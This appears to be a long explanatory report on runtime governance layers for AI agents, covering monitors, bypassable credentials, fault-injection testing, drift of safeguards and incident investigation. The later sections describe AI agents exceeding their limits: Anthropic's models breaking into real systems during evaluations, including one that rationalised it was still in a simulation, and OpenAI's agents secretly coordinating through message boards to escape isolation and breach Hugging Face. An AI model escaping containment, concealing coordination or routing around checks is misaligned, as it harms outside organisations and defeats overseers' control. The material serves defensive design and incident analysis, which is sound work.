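In the tests, checks belonged to individual tools, so an action that one tool refused could still go ahead through another. The paths from agents to the system are also easy to miscount. *Governed MCP* (2026) first claimed that all 123 paths passed through its check, but withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, of which 43 did.

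Builders can close such gaps by moving the check to a lower level of the system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests through which programs ask the operating system for files and other resources, before the system carries them out. Hempel and colleagues run the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and check everything that crosses its boundary. The monitor then treats a tool call and a script the agent has written the same way, and neither can bypass it. This adds about two milliseconds per operation.

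A check placed lower in the system covers more operations but has less information about what they mean. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a check's position determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can block. A monitor at the boundary of a virtual machine can detect data going to the payment service, but it can't recognize the second refund on order 1001 unless somebody programs it to read the format. The shop therefore needs a low-level check to block every route except the one through the layer, and the layer to apply the $100 rule.

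The mechanism should be small enough to verify completely, which nobody can do with a language model. Hempel and colleagues therefore limit what the reviewing model can do. It decides only on deferred actions and can't release anything the fixed policy has refused. If an attacker deceives it, some harmful actions may get out, but every action still has to go through the monitor. That guarantee assumes that the monitor, the virtual machine and the computer underneath all work correctly.

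### A refusal that doesn't stop the payment

In the invented shop, a customer who has already received $60 on an order asks for another $90. The layer adds the amounts and, because the $150 total is over the limit, passes the request to the manager. The manager rejects it, so the layer refuses the call.

The program that runs the agent still holds a payment credential from before the shop had a layer. It also contains a retry routine that a developer wrote for network failures. The routine handles the layer's refusal as a network failure and sends the request straight to the payment service, which accepts the credential and pays $90. The customer now has $150, although the layer's log shows a refusal.

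The constraint, the record and the manager's decision were all correct, and the decision came in time. The layer had the shop's permission to refuse, but it couldn't enforce a refusal, because the payment service accepts any request made with a valid credential, with or without the layer's approval. The failure didn't require the agent to misbehave.

Telling the agent to respect refusals wouldn't have helped, and repairing the retry routine would close only one route. The shop has to change what the credential can do:

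1. It gives the payment key to the layer alone. The agent's program gets a credential that can only submit requests to the layer.
2. It revokes the old credential and looks for copies in configuration files, logs and other programs.
3. It has the payment service reject refund requests that come from anywhere except the layer.
4. It gets the finance department, which owns the payment account, to agree in writing that the support manager can have a key revoked at any hour.

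The last step is to give the manager the right to act, which is easy to forget because the first three steps seem to solve the whole problem. Without that right, the manager might discover a leaked key on Saturday and have to wait until Monday for someone in finance to cancel it.

### Where to leave the work

Stopping a system is safe only if nothing gets worse once it stops. Engineers of aircraft and robots can't assume this, since an aircraft can't simply stop in the air. They use runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler fallback controller when the main one becomes unsafe. Qin and colleagues credit the Simplex architecture with pioneering this arrangement, in which a well-verified controller can override a more capable but less verified one.

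When to switch depends on what the simple fallback controller can recover from. By the time the aircraft is in danger, the fallback may no longer be able to save it. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still recover after the main controller takes one more step, and switch immediately if the fallback could not.

The shop's fallback can be a short program that records the customer's claim, sends a fixed acknowledgement and puts the case in the manager's queue. It can't issue refunds, so it needs far less checking than the agent. But the shop should only let the agent start work that the fallback or a person could finish.

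Suppose the agent is paying the batch of fifty $40 refunds for a late delivery, and the layer stops it after twenty. Thirty customers are still waiting. If someone restarts the batch from the beginning, the first twenty customers receive another $40 each. Their totals reach only $80, so the $100 rule allows every one of the duplicate payments, and the shop loses $800. The right safe state depends on when the layer steps in:

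| When the layer intervenes | Harm from an immediate stop | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Before any payment | Nobody follows up the claim | The case is in the manager's queue |
| After sending a payment, before the result | A restart may pay twice | The amount stays reserved until the payment service reports the result |
| Halfway through a batch | Some customers wait, and a restart may repeat payments | The current payment is complete, and the layer has saved a list of the unpaid orders |

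Robots make this harder because some physical effects, such as a dropped object or a collision, cannot be undone. In simulation, Qin and colleagues' layer recovered successfully in 90.7% of cases and failed in the other 9.3%.

### Controls without owners

A fallback also needs someone to invoke it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* found that published safety frameworks mention a power to pause, restrict or reroute a model, including a fallback to a weaker trusted model or a human-led process, but don't name anyone who holds that power.

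This is one of about 50 findings from the study's first pass through company publications and enacted law. Those sources describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail but contain much less about who sets the policies and coordinates the controllers. Three gaps stood out.

Like the power to pause, three other control actions had no named executor: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk with quarterly summaries, and reporting incidents.

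No author was named for the policies behind four well-described enforcement mechanisms: access control, the list of permitted commands, the sandbox, and automated tests that flag code changes affecting security. These mechanisms can only be as strict as their policies. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so many small exceptions can loosen a policy without anyone judging their combined effect.

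The third gap is that a senior safety officer may authorise temporary internal use of a model before its full audit, but the analysts found nobody with matching authority to narrow deployment. Their appendix, however, also gives the officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" deployment scope. The firmer finding is that no one is named as responsible for pulling back a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

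The analysts caution that a gap in the public record doesn't mean nobody is responsible, because a company may have internal owners it doesn't disclose. They find the gaps more telling for catastrophic risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because California's SB 53 requires these and outsiders should be able to verify them. Any company can check itself for the same gaps by writing a person's name beside each control action and each policy.

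### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to use a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

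The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, but for certain biometric identification systems, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It deals mainly with technical power. Article 26 adds the organisational side by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a manager who has a stop button still needs the shop's permission to use it.

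### When controllers disagree

Giving several people and programs the power to intervene creates conflicts. In the invented shop, the layer pauses refunds because of a suspicious pattern. Another program, which monitors for outages, detects that no refund has gone out for ten minutes and restarts the agent with its default permissions. The restart removes the pause, even though both programs are working as designed. Restarts need particular attention because Li and colleagues found that resuming a coding agent's session restored its content but not its permission mode.

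In factories, each worker who repairs a machine puts a personal padlock on its power switch, and the machine can't start until every lock is off. Software holds on an agent can work the same way. Each controller that pauses the agent places its own hold with a reason, and only that controller or a named superior can remove it. A forgotten hold would keep the agent off indefinitely, so every hold also needs an owner and a time for review.

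When commands conflict, following the stricter one is a sensible default, but the half-finished batch shows why this rule needs exceptions. If the layer orders an immediate stop and the manager orders the current payment to finish first, the manager's order may be safer.

### Limits on the layer's own power

Requisite variety is a reason to give the layer more responses, and the reference monitor is a reason to send every action through it. A layer that has both is powerful, and its failure can affect every action. For example, if only the layer holds the payment key, a crash stops all refunds, and an attacker who takes over the layer gets the key.

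Research on monitors offers little guidance on outages. Hempel and colleagues leave availability out of their study. Li and colleagues tested two coding agents' monitors by replacing the underlying model's replies with faulty ones or none at all. Both monitors blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retrying. Blocking the action protects the system but leaves the work undone. A second copy of the layer would help with a crash, but not with a bad rule that both copies share.

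For longer outages, the shop can let the manager issue refunds on the payment company's own website, with a second person's approval and a cap of, say, $500 a day. The layer has to add these refunds to its totals before it resumes handling refunds, or it will allow more on orders that have already reached their refund limit.

To limit misuse, the shop can let the layer act only on payments the agent has proposed. The layer may lower, hold or refuse a payment, but it may not raise a payment, change its recipient or create a new one. The payment company can also enforce a daily ceiling that the layer can't change, which limits the loss if an attacker gains full control of the layer. The layer should send its records to a log that neither it nor the agent can edit.

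People can misuse the layer too, or simply misconfigure it. The shop can make commands that narrow the agent's powers easy to give and those that widen them harder:

| Decision | Who may make it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause refunds | The layer, the manager or the engineer on duty | The manager, after checking the reason for the pause |
| Revoke the agent's credential | The manager or the engineer on duty | The manager and the engineer together |
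| Lower the $100 limit | The manager | The manager and the shop's owner together |
| Raise the $100 limit | The manager and the shop's owner together | Either of them alone |

This asymmetry makes a mistaken restriction slow to undo. If the manager lowers the limit to $10 by mistake on a busy Saturday and the owner can't be reached, nearly every refund goes to the manager until the owner replies. The shop can reduce the damage by having every emergency change expire after a day unless someone renews it, but if a restriction expires while the fraud continues, the losses start again.

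## Testing the layer and keeping it valid

A layer that has stopped enforcing the shop's $100 refund limit looks like it is working until someone asks for more than $100, because smaller refunds still go out and the log still records approvals. The shop therefore has to break parts of the layer on purpose and check what happens, a practice called fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces its use on live systems, known as chaos engineering, to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's own services.

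### Five things to break

The table gives one test for each requirement of the invented refund agent. The testers use dummy orders and a test account with the payment company, so no real money moves.

| Requirement | What the testers break | What the layer should do | What record should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | They remove the running-total rule and request $40 | Send the request to the manager, because no rule permits it | The version of the rule set and the words "no matching rule" |
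| Process model | They load yesterday's totals and request $40 on an order that received $80 today | Notice that the record is out of date and hold the refund | The age of the record and the $80 difference |
| Feedback | They hold back the confirmation of a $60 refund and request another $60 on the order | Count the first refund as paid and send the second to the manager | An open entry for the first refund and the reason for the escalation |
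| Timeliness | They take the checker offline and let its answer arrive after ten minutes | Reserve the amount, pass the case to the manager after five minutes and discard the late answer | The missing check, the handover and the discarded answer |
| Authority | They withdraw issue_refund during a session, then call the payment service with the agent's old key | Refuse the next call, while the payment service rejects the direct one | The time of the withdrawal and a refusal in each system's log |

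Tests of ordinary tasks are a poor substitute for testing agents' restrictions directly. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 small changes to ten systems of cooperating agents and checked whether test suites detected them. In an airline's system, for example, they removed the rule that stopped the agent for general questions from changing seat bookings. Customers still got good answers, so most tests still passed. Three suites modelled on common testing habits detected between 40% and 56% of the 177 changes that could lead an agent to make a forbidden call.

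Agents seldom try a forbidden action unless somebody asks for it, so a test of a restriction has to include a request for the action it forbids. A fourth suite included such a request for every restriction and detected every change, but the study counted only changes that such a suite could detect. The researchers also built the three weaker suites themselves, so the percentages may not match what real teams' tests would catch.

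To test the running total, testers can request two $90 refunds on one order and check that the second reaches the manager. They should then rerun the test with the old per-call rule, which lets both refunds through. If the test still passes, it isn't checking the total.

An LLM may propose something different each time, which makes runs hard to compare. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) solves this by freezing the model's proposals before injecting faults. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, use scripted requests and no model. They disabled five safeguards in their runtime one at a time and reran 43 tests. Every removal caused at least one test to fail, but the number varied. Fifteen failed without the supplier eligibility check, and only two failed without the record of completed requests. Someone tidying up the test suite could delete those two and leave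 that safeguard untested.

### Checking what really happened

Testers can't rely on the layer's own log to judge whether a test passed. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi killed the runtime at a chosen moment and restarted it, 60 times. Every trial ended with a report of success, but a separate database of the real effects showed that the action had happened twice in 25 of them. They deliberately included setups without a lasting record or without protection against repeated requests, so 25 in 60 is not a failure rate to expect in practice. The shop can do a similar check by reading the payment company's test account after each trial.

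A log can also be wrong because the checker is faulty. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which tests tools for diagnosing agent failures, includes an injected fault in which a guardrail logs "pass" for a request that breaks the policy. It keeps a separate record of each injected fault, so the log can be compared with that record.

Testing the system with the checker offline takes several tests, because a checker can fail in several ways. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional policy check in Google's Gemini CLI that uses a model to judge whether a tool call is acceptable. The check allows the call if the model's reply is empty, the program can't parse it, or the request fails. Five of the six routes through the code end in "allow". Two later guards would block the call after a checker error, but earlier code has already turned the error into an approval before it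 reaches them. Testing each guard separately would miss this, so testers need to send a request through the whole chain and see whether the tool runs.

The robot controller in *AuthGuard-R* (2026) refuses ordinary actions and returns a reason code when its state is stale, a field is missing or the checker fails. A few emergency actions, such as stopping motion, can be authorised in advance. The shop should likewise confirm that the manager can still stop the agent while the checker is down.

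Stale data needs its own test because the agent probably won't notice it. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reruns an agent's task with a fault in a tool's reply, such as a timeout or a week-old value. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using the wrong data. AgentCheck can replay the same fault after a repair to check whether the repair worked.

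Each test also needs a number that separates a pass from a fail. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, uses STPA to derive such numbers for a proposed warehouse robot. For example, when the robot's perception degrades, it must slow to at most 0.5 metres per second within two seconds in every fault-injection trial. All safety commands must also arrive within 50 milliseconds, which engineers would check by disrupting communications. These are targets for a design still in development, but a tester could apply them without having to interpret a vague term such as "promptly".

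### What a clean result proves

A result of "no misses" means little without the number of tests. Waghmare and Sufi found an extreme case in their own software, which checks the evidence for replacing one supplier with another. The software accepted a record with no test cases, because "every case matched" is true when there are none.

Suppose the layer misses a share *p* of harmful actions. If the test cases are independent, the chance that it catches *n* of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

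(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

- 300 harmful actions without a miss: p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%
- 3,000 harmful actions without a miss: p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If the agent attempts ten harmful actions a day, as in the earlier invented example, a 1% miss rate lets one through every ten days on average, and a 0.1% rate lets one through every hundred. One miss in 300 test cases raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%. After repairing the fault, the team needs new cases, because it has fitted the layer to the original 300 and rerunning them doesn't bring the limit back to 1%.

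The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and drawn from the same mix as the real ones. Three hundred rewordings of one fraud are closer to one test than to 300. Waghmare and Sufi make this point about their own work, where 50 variants of a fault are not 50 different faults. Repeating an identical request adds no information when testing a fixed rule, and when testing a model it shows only how much the answers to that request vary.

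The mix is harder to get right. Suppose the shop tests 3,000 harmful single refunds without a miss, but 5% of real harmful requests use the batch field that nobody tested, and the layer misses all of those. The real miss rate could then be:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

Another 30,000 single refunds would hardly change this figure. Fraudsters make it worse because they will use the gap for most of their requests once they find it. Realistic test sets have the same weakness. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its faults on public GitHub reports, which over-represent the problems people bother to report. It therefore describes its fault profile as a stress test rather than a certification instrument.

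### The robot evaluation

Qin and colleagues' test of their robot governance layer, published in April 2026, shows how much good rates depend on the setup. The robot was a simulated arm on a mobile base. Each of the 1,000 trials used one of six abilities and one of four environments, which ranged from a permissive simulation to a space shared with people. In half the trials, the agent attempted something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the rest, a permitted action went wrong, for instance through excessive force or a person coming too close.

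The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.5% for simple fixed rules. It missed 17 of 507, mostly actions that used abilities allowed in general but not in the environment where the agent used them. By the same kind of calculation as above, the true miss rate could be about 5%. The layer refused none of the 493 legitimate actions, but the true false-refusal rate could be up to 0.6%. Qin and colleagues attribute the absence of false refusals to the clear line between permitted and forbidden actions in their simulation, and they expect some in real use.

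The recovery tests introduced failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path. The recovery rate was 90.7% with the layer and 33.4% for a robot with no governance. Returning to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions have no earlier state to restore.

The layer's 61.3% runtime detection rate is weaker evidence. The simulated monitor notices each violation with a probability the researchers chose for each environment. Those probabilities average 60%, so the result mostly reflects their choice. To address this, they varied the probability from 0 to 1, which moved detection from 0% to 96.4%. This confirms that the probability matters, but doesn't show what a real camera or force sensor could achieve. They also warn that a more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms, which this test doesn't measure. Detection also can't explain why only 79.6% of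 unsafe actions continued with the probability at zero, when all of them continued once the researchers removed the monitor.

The removal tests are more useful to a builder. Qin and colleagues took out one component at a time:

| Component removed | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Runtime violations detected | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 58.5% | 93.0% |
| Admission check | 50.9% | 58.4% | 91.2% |
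| Policy check | 56.7% | 61.1% | 92.2% |
| Runtime monitor | 97.2% | 0% | 89.9% |
| Recovery manager | 97.2% | 57.8% | 31.1% |
| Human approval | 79.3% | 60.5% | 91.6% |

A team that tracked only interception could lose the monitor or the recovery manager without noticing. The figures come from one simulated robot. The researchers injected every violation, made the six runtime types equally frequent and rebuilt two of the rival systems from published descriptions. The tests don't show how the layer would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

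### Measures for daily use

Acceptance tests describe the layer on the day of the test. To find out whether it still works in March, the shop needs figures from daily operation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends several for AI companies, including monitoring coverage, the time from alert to intervention, the workload of reviewers, and the number and age of exceptions. Misses and false refusals complete the shop's list:

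| Measure | How the shop can calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of actions covered | Agent payments that match a decision by the layer, divided by all agent payments in the payment company's records |
| Misses | Planted harmful requests that the layer allowed, divided by all planted requests |
| False refusals | Refusals that a second person judges wrong, divided by all refusals in the sample |
| Time from alert to intervention | From the monitor's alert to the first blocked payment, with the slowest case as well as the median |
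| Exceptions | The number in force, and the age of the oldest |
| Reviewer load | Minutes needed for the day's cases, divided by minutes available |

To calculate the first measure, coverage, the shop has to divide by the payment company's total. If it divides by the calls in the layer's own log, coverage will always be 100%, because payments that bypassed the layer aren't in that log.

Misses are the hardest errors to count because nobody reports them. The invented checker from earlier catches 95% of the ten harmful calls among 10,000 a day, so it misses one every two days on average. It allows about 9,790 calls a day, and somebody who reads 100 of them each day would find a miss about once every 200 days. Testers can estimate the miss rate much sooner by planting harmful requests on dummy orders, but only for the kinds of harm they think of.

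A falling number of refusals can mean that fraud has declined or that the layer has stopped detecting it. *FIRE* (2026), which builds runtime policies from agents' past failures, records data that can distinguish the two. For each attempt, it records whether the risky situation arose, whether the policy fired, whether the agent then complied, and whether the final check passed. If risky situations are as common as before but the policy fires less often, the policy needs attention.

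The shop also has to decide when to act on a change in a figure. In Negri's design, a fall of more than 5% in a safety measure starts an investigation within 24 hours. That threshold works for a fleet of robots with thousands of readings, but in a shop that plants 20 requests a month, a single miss lowers the rate by five percentage points. The shop should therefore investigate every miss and use percentages only for the yearly figures.

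### How working safeguards decline

Safeguards can weaken even when everyone does their job. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses FRAM to look for ways this could happen in a generic AI company and describes four patterns.

Correlated drift occurs when the same pressures gradually loosen several controls. People grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken the controls. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If each check's miss rate rises to 30%, together they miss 2.7%, or 27 times as much. If they also start to miss the same actions, the combined rate can approach 30%.

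A model upgrade can immediately create gaps in monitoring, because the company tuned its monitors to the old model's behavior and the new model may behave differently or be capable of more. The risk is greatest when staff get the new model before the company has finished testing it.

The third pattern develops over months. The agent's code enters the codebase, which the agent then reads as context for its next task. Its tests and documentation become the standard for what looks normal, so any consistent bias ends up in the tests that should catch it. Something similar could happen in the shop if its fraud monitor learned what a normal refund looks like from refunds the agent had already paid, including fraudulent ones.

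The fourth pattern is that reviewers anchor on the agent's explanation, which is why the shop's manager should see the order before the agent's reasons. Anchoring doesn't require time pressure or gradual change, so it can affect the first review as much as the thousandth.

The analysts derived all four patterns from public documents and have not observed any of them in a company. They used an LLM to suggest candidates and discarded some that didn't hold up, including one about data leaking through side effects, which was unrealistic given the safeguards they assumed. They also assumed that nobody is trying to defeat the controls. The patterns are best treated as hypotheses that a company can check against its own figures. Correlated drift, for example, should appear as an increase in the number and age of exceptions, together with more missed test requests.

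### When to test again

The patterns suggest events after which the shop should stop relying on its old results:

| Trigger | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| A new model or model version | Limit the agent to read_order until it has passed the harmful requests and a set of ordinary ones |
| A new tool, or new parameters on an old one | List every effect a call can now have, and test each, as the batch refunds would have required |
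| A changed permission | Try the actions that should still be forbidden, and compare all permissions with the written policy |
| Rising volume | Recalculate the time budget and the reviewers' queue |
| An expired exception | Confirm that it no longer works, or have its owner renew it with a reason and a new date |

Software can raise most of these triggers by comparing the live configuration with a stored copy. But providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the shop should also run a few planted requests every day.

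Slow drift may never set off a trigger, because each step is too small. A review on a fixed date can find it, as long as the shop compares the layer with the version that passed the original acceptance tests. Comparing each month with the one before would show only small changes. The original tests should also stay where the agent can't edit them, or they could drift too.

These reviews take time, and an organization that reruns all of them after every change will soon start skipping them. It can limit the work by repeating only the tests whose results the change could affect. For example, a new e-mail template doesn't require another test of the payment lock.

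### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to TechInformed, the guidance tells organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before expanding an agent's autonomy. The shop could follow it by starting with a $20 limit and raising it only after the agent passes the tests at the higher amount.

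The EU AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life, and Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market. Like the Act's oversight rules, these duties were postponed and probably wouldn't cover the refund agent. Negri also matches continuous monitoring and validation during operation with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the functional safety of AI that he lists as expected in 2026. This is a high-level assessment of his own design, not a certification.

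*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* finds that current AI regulation doesn't generally require companies to disclose operating figures such as alert times or the age of exceptions. It recommends that regulators consider asking for them periodically. Publishing all the data could help attackers, since a list of exceptions would reveal weak points. The paper therefore proposes that companies publish totals or redacted figures and give the complete data to a designated auditor in confidence.

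## Working out which requirement failed after an incident

Tests and monthly figures will miss some faults, so the shop will eventually have to explain a loss. It can organise the investigation around the same five requirements that guided the layer's design.

### A procedure

The investigator first rebuilds the timeline from records that the agent could not have written, such as the payment company's. The timeline should show when each event happened and when each controller learned of it, because the gap between the two is often the most useful evidence in the file.

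The next job is to go through the controllers, including the people and any outside organisation that could have acted. At each important moment, what did this controller believe? What had it been told? What could it do, and how long did it have? The answers usually point to one or more unmet requirements:

| What the investigator finds | Unmet requirement |
|---|---|
| The controller had the right facts, but no rule that it could check forbade the action | Constraints |
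| The information existed but never reached the controller | Feedback |
| The information arrived, and the controller went on believing something else | Process model |
| The controller decided correctly, but after the harm | Timeliness |
| The controller decided correctly and in time, but lacked the power or the right to carry out the decision | Authority |

Suppose the invented shop discovers that one order has received $130 in refunds without approval. An employee refunded $70 by hand at 9:00. At 9:20 the agent proposed another $60, and the layer allowed it because its record for the order showed $0. The unmet requirement is feedback, because nobody had connected manual refunds to the layer, although the wrong record makes it look like a fault in the process model. If the payment company had sent a notice at 9:01 and the layer had discarded it because it matched no call, the fault would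 lie in the process model. Reprogramming how the layer handles notices would fix that fault but not the missing feedback.

Most incidents involve several unmet requirements. For each one, the investigator can ask whether the loss would still have happened if the shop had met that requirement and everything else had stayed the same.

### Blaming the agent, and judging with hindsight

"The agent misbehaved" is often true, but it is a poor place to end an investigation. Organizations install a governance layer because agents sometimes propose the wrong action, so this finding only confirms that the layer was needed. Stopping there is like blaming the loss of the Mars Polar Lander on the jolt to its legs, which the engineers expected. The finding also tends to lead to firmer instructions or more training, neither of which is enforcement.

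Someone should still study the agent's conduct. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and, for the most serious ones, to investigate what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The findings help a builder judge how strong the layer has to be, but not which part of it failed.

The opposite mistake is to blame a person for missing a warning that looks obvious only in hindsight. When most alerts are false, as in the earlier invented example, an investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the real one immediately, but the person on duty could not. The investigator should record what else that person saw the same day and what the written procedure required. It also helps to give the whole day's alerts to a colleague who hasn't heard about the incident. If the colleague dismisses the same alert, the alert or the procedure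 needs fixing.

It is still fair to hold an organisation responsible for not running checks that it could have run at the time, whatever it believed.

### Anthropic's evaluations: a belief that nobody checked

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model attacks a fictional company to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a partner company, supplied some of the test environments.

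People at both companies believed that these environments had no internet access, and Anthropic told the models so in its prompt. The environments did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the companies. The models searched for their targets, reached real systems and, for most of each run, treated them as part of the exercise.

The harm differed between the three incidents:

- In four runs, a model took credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
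- In another run, a model published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
- In the last, a model broke into one company's application after it failed to reach its fictional target.

The earliest of these runs date from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents a day later and sent out notices on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of the disclosure had not detected anything themselves.

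So Anthropic had the authority to stop the tests and used it within hours of having a reason to. The process model failed first, because the operators had a false picture of the network. Feedback should have corrected that picture, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The kind of feedback greatly affects how soon a failure is found. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had caused harm. Someone choosing transcripts at random would have had to read more than 15,000 to have an even chance of finding one. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each test could have exposed the open network path on the first day.

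The prompt also lacked a constraint. It said there was no internet access but set no limits on where to look for the hidden text. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept the models off the internet. That may be right, but the list would still have been an instruction, and the limit should be enforced at the network.

Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it applies to its public models, to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Without them, the only protection left was isolation, which was missing. The models could not catch the operators' mistake either, because the prompt had repeated it to them.

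It is still unclear how much to blame the models. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and most of the evidence, but not all, fits that view. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but did not stop in any of them. Claude Mythos 5 worked out that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's conduct fell short, and that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish that newer models behave better.

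Anthropic promised wider monitoring of test transcripts, better tools for investigations and stricter checks on its suppliers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in training. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face: warnings that did not travel

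Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents were working in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off, and one internal research model did most of the damage.

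The report allows an investigator to set what happened beside what OpenAI knew:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training, and left each other messages in a shared internal service | An internal team observed both kinds of activity around this time |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | After an alert, responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
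| 5 July | Had held administrator control of the shared service since late June | Responders found the compromise, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Had not detected the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
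| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

The attribution came about almost by accident. In Willison's retelling (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found while investigating, and learned that they had already been revoked. Both companies had been investigating the same intrusion from opposite ends.

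The scale of the communication became clear only later. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI staff had come across the practice at least twice by the end of June. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. The feedback existed inside the company but did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

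That left the leaders with a poor process model. In early July, OpenAI treated the problem as a compromised piece of software and closed the weaknesses it had found. Closing one route isn't enough if a large group of agents is cooperating to get round a restriction. The agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. The messages would also have shown the leaders what was driving the agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

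The response was also late. The agents gained administrator-level access in several places less than 13 hours after first running code on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack began. Responders then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, which was slow, but most of the delay came before the alert.

The evidence on constraints and authority is less direct. OpenAI is now setting thresholds at which staff must escalate unauthorised communication between agents, defining who may pause or end an activity, and building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once. This suggests that the escalation rules, the authority to stop activities and the tools for doing so were all incomplete in June, although the report doesn't describe anyone trying and failing to stop a run.

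Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Such warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. On 27 June, responders saw agents probing a network during a hacking test, which is close to what agents are meant to do in such a test. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. It had learned two days earlier that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and although it had repaired the service, it hadn't established why so many agents were attacking it.

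OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is limited evidence that the monitoring works, because OpenAI expanded it in response to this incident, and a new incident would be a better test.

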